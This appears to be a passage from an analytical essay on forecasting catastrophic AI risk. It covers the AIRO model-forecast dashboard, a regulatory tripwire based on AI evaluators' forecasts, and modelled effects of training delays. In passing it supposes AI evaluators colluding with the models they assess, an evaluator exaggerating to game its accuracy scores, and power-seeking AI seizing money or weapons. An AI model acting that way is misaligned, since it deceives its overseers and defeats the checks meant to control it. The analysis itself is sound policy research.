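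The last row resembles the study's top question, since both combine a warning with a failure to respond. That combination is informative because the danger is probably high and nothing has reduced it. But a single yes-or-no question about the combination cannot separate the effect of the warning from the effect of the failed response, because if the answer is no, people may have responded well to a disaster or there may have been no disaster. To learn how much the response matters, researchers would have to ask separately about the same number of deaths followed by an effective response.

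The same study includes another trigger that depends on a response. Its "power-seeking behavior warning shot" counts only if an AI system does something like take control of money or weapons and its developers then try to disable or destroy it at a cost of more than $5 million. If the developers noticed the behavior and did nothing, arguably the most alarming case, the question would resolve no.

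### Forecasts from AI models

AI models can answer far more of these questions than a human panel. In September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute launched the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), a dashboard that publishes the median of new risk forecasts made each week by four leading models. The Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports the first results. The models gave a 0.47% chance that AI will cause a catastrophe killing at least a tenth of humanity before 2031, and a 6% chance before 2051, three times the expert panel's 2%.

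AIRO also estimates how the risk depends on AI progress over the next six months. Each model first predicts the highest score that any AI will reach on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general measure of AI ability. It then forecasts the risk if progress is faster, with a score at the 75th percentile of its prediction. In September, the forecast probability of a catastrophe by 2030 was 1.42 times as high under this assumption, which would raise 0.47% to about 0.67%.

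This is a much smaller change than the expert panel's, whose forecasts for 2030 were 12 times as high under rapid progress as under slow progress. But the panel compared two worlds that have little in common, while a score at the 75th percentile would be ordinary good luck for AI developers. The smaller step has advantages like those Leeper and Zha saw in modest policy changes. The forecaster doesn't have to imagine unfamiliar institutions, and everyone will know the score within six months. Governments could still respond at any time before 2030, so the 1.42 mixes danger and response, as the panel's figures do.

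The launch white paper for the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) adds preliminary forecasts conditional on policy scenarios. *AIRO* describes conditional forecasts as "a way to study how capabilities and policy interventions shape catastrophic risk". "Shape" implies causation, but conditional forecasts can also reflect selection. This is a bigger problem for policy scenarios than for benchmark scores, because governments adopt policies in reaction to danger. One of AIRO's four models at launch, Claude Opus 5, had shown this problem in FutureSearch's example about a pause on AI training. If an AIRO policy forecast shows a safety measure raising the risk, readers should first check whether the prompt told the models to treat the measure as imposed from outside.

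Alexander reports that an earlier test by the Institute found that AI models performed worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. AIRO's unconditional 0.47% therefore has better support than its conditional figures, although nobody can yet check the models' accuracy on catastrophes of any kind.

Agreement among models adds little support to a forecast. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) compared the answers of many models with those of 1,321 AI researchers. The middle 90% of models answered between 3.5% and 15.8%, and the middle 90% of researchers between 0% and 70%. Newer models agreed with each other more closely than older ones, and 88% of answers named loss of control over AI as the main cause. Models that learn from similar text could easily share a mistaken view of how governments will respond, and the median of four of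 them would then repeat the mistake.

### Using forecasts as a tripwire

Abaluck wants to base regulation on forecasts from AI evaluators that can read a company's code, training runs and research notes. Each evaluator would estimate the chance of a particular disaster within 1, 3, 6 and 12 months, "conditional on current/planned R&D continuing". If the estimate exceeded a threshold, regulators would pause the company's work until the estimated risk of resuming had stayed low for a fixed period. Abaluck leaves the threshold open, but says a 10% risk of extinction within a year would clearly require immediate action.

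The business-as-usual assumption is much easier to defend over short horizons. Suppose that each month there is a 10% chance that somebody outside the company, such as a government or a DNA supplier, does something that changes the risk. The chance that nobody does is 90% over one month but only 28% over 12 months. A one-month forecast that assumes no response therefore describes a likely future, and it hardly matters whether the evaluator allows for responses.

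The tripwire itself creates a more serious problem for the 12-month forecast. Suppose half of all planned models are dangerous, with a 12% chance of causing a disaster if development continues for a year, and the other half are harmless. At the start, nobody can tell which is which. If development continued no matter what, the risk would be 6%. But everyone expects later forecasts to expose four-fifths of the dangerous models in time to stop them. In the cases where development does continue for 12 months, only one model in six is dangerous, so the risk is 2%.

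With a threshold of 5%, a regulator who uses the observational 2% would let the work continue, while one who uses the interventional 6% would pause it. The observational forecast would stay low until a model had shown signs of danger, even though Abaluck's purpose is to act before dangerous capabilities appear. The proposal's condition could mean either forecast, and adding the words "even if later forecasts call for a pause" would make clear that it means the interventional one.

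Forecasts are also scored only when they fall below the threshold for a pause. If an evaluator gives every new model an 8% chance of disaster, regulators pause every model and nobody can check the 8%. Even below the threshold, disasters are so rare that the scores would reveal little. Abaluck proposes testing evaluators on more frequent events, such as benchmark results, model release dates and minor security incidents. This would expose an evaluator with poor judgment or poor information, but not one that predicts release dates well and exaggerates disasters. An evaluator trained for accuracy could also learn to exaggerate if doing so improved its scores.

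Companies might hide information to avoid a pause, so Abaluck proposes audits, large fines and criminal liability. The evaluators might collude with the models they assess, so he would use several evaluators from different developers and keep their identities secret from the companies. A company could also get a low forecast by submitting a cautious plan and then drifting away from it. The forecast would no longer apply because it assumed the company would follow the plan, but only an auditor who compared the plan with the company's work would notice.

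A company that became more careful to keep its forecast low would also make the original forecast wrong. Abaluck counts this as a success, and for a regulator it is one. Anyone later judging the evaluators by their accuracy would have to remember that the forecasts were meant to change what companies did.

Nobody knows how much risk such a scheme would remove. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) uses numbers from an example by the AI Futures Project, in which independent assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps it. The example assumes a 75% chance of catastrophe if AI development goes ahead at full speed and about 40% under the cap. The paper uses these judgments as illustrative inputs and also tries 25% for the full-speed case. If the cap reduced that smaller risk by the same proportion, the reduction would be about 12 percentage points instead of 35. The case for the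 scheme therefore depends heavily on a business-as-usual forecast. "Full speed" is also an incomplete description of business as usual, because a company could work as fast as possible and still add safeguards.

### How much time a delay buys

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports the AI Futures Project's estimate of how much time Anthropic gained by delaying its next training run by six weeks. The group's model gave a median of two to three extra days before dangerous capabilities arrive, though Lifland thinks the true effect is a little larger. The effect is small because Anthropic delayed only the main training run and continued its research.

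The group also modeled waiting periods, during which a company may not use a newly trained model for AI research. Anthropic has promised to try a 14-day wait, and its chief executive has proposed a legal minimum of 60 to 90 days. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, ran the same model for a later milestone, AI that far exceeds human ability:

| Waiting period | AI research fully automated (Lifland) | Nearly all office work automated (Lifland) | Superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
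|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks later | about 4 weeks later | 37 days later |
| 60 days | about 2 months later (60 to 90 days) | 3.5 to 5 months later (60 to 90 days) | 126 days later |

The estimates are roughly consistent with each other, but this is only weak confirmation because they come from the same model. If the model is wrong about how much research speeds up as AI improves, all of the estimates are wrong.

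They are interventional forecasts, because a modeler can run the simulation with and without the delay and change nothing else. This avoids the selection problem that would arise if companies delayed models because they had seen something worrying.

The estimate that the delay gains two to three days can never be scored against an outcome. If dangerous capabilities arrive on March 10, 2028, the estimate implies that they would have arrived on March 7 or 8 without the delay, but nobody will observe that history. The arrival date doesn't help, because forecasts of it are uncertain by months or years, and the same date would be equally plausible if the delay had gained two days, six weeks or nothing. Researchers can, however, test the assumptions behind the estimate. For example, a company could randomly assign some of its research teams to keep using an older model for two weeks and measure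 how much slower they work.

Even an accurate estimate of the time gained would capture only part of the delay's effect on risk. Anthropic said that it delayed training to improve security and alignment, and Amodei argues in the essay announcing the delay that the size of the risk depends on how carefully developers and governments act. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 20%, and six weeks of security work removes a twentieth of that risk. The delay would then have cut the risk by one percentage point, even if it had not postponed dangerous AI at all. Lifland makes clear that the two to three days measure only the delay in capabilities. Estimating the rest of the effect would require a second counterfactual forecast, of how much of the security work Anthropic would have done anyway.
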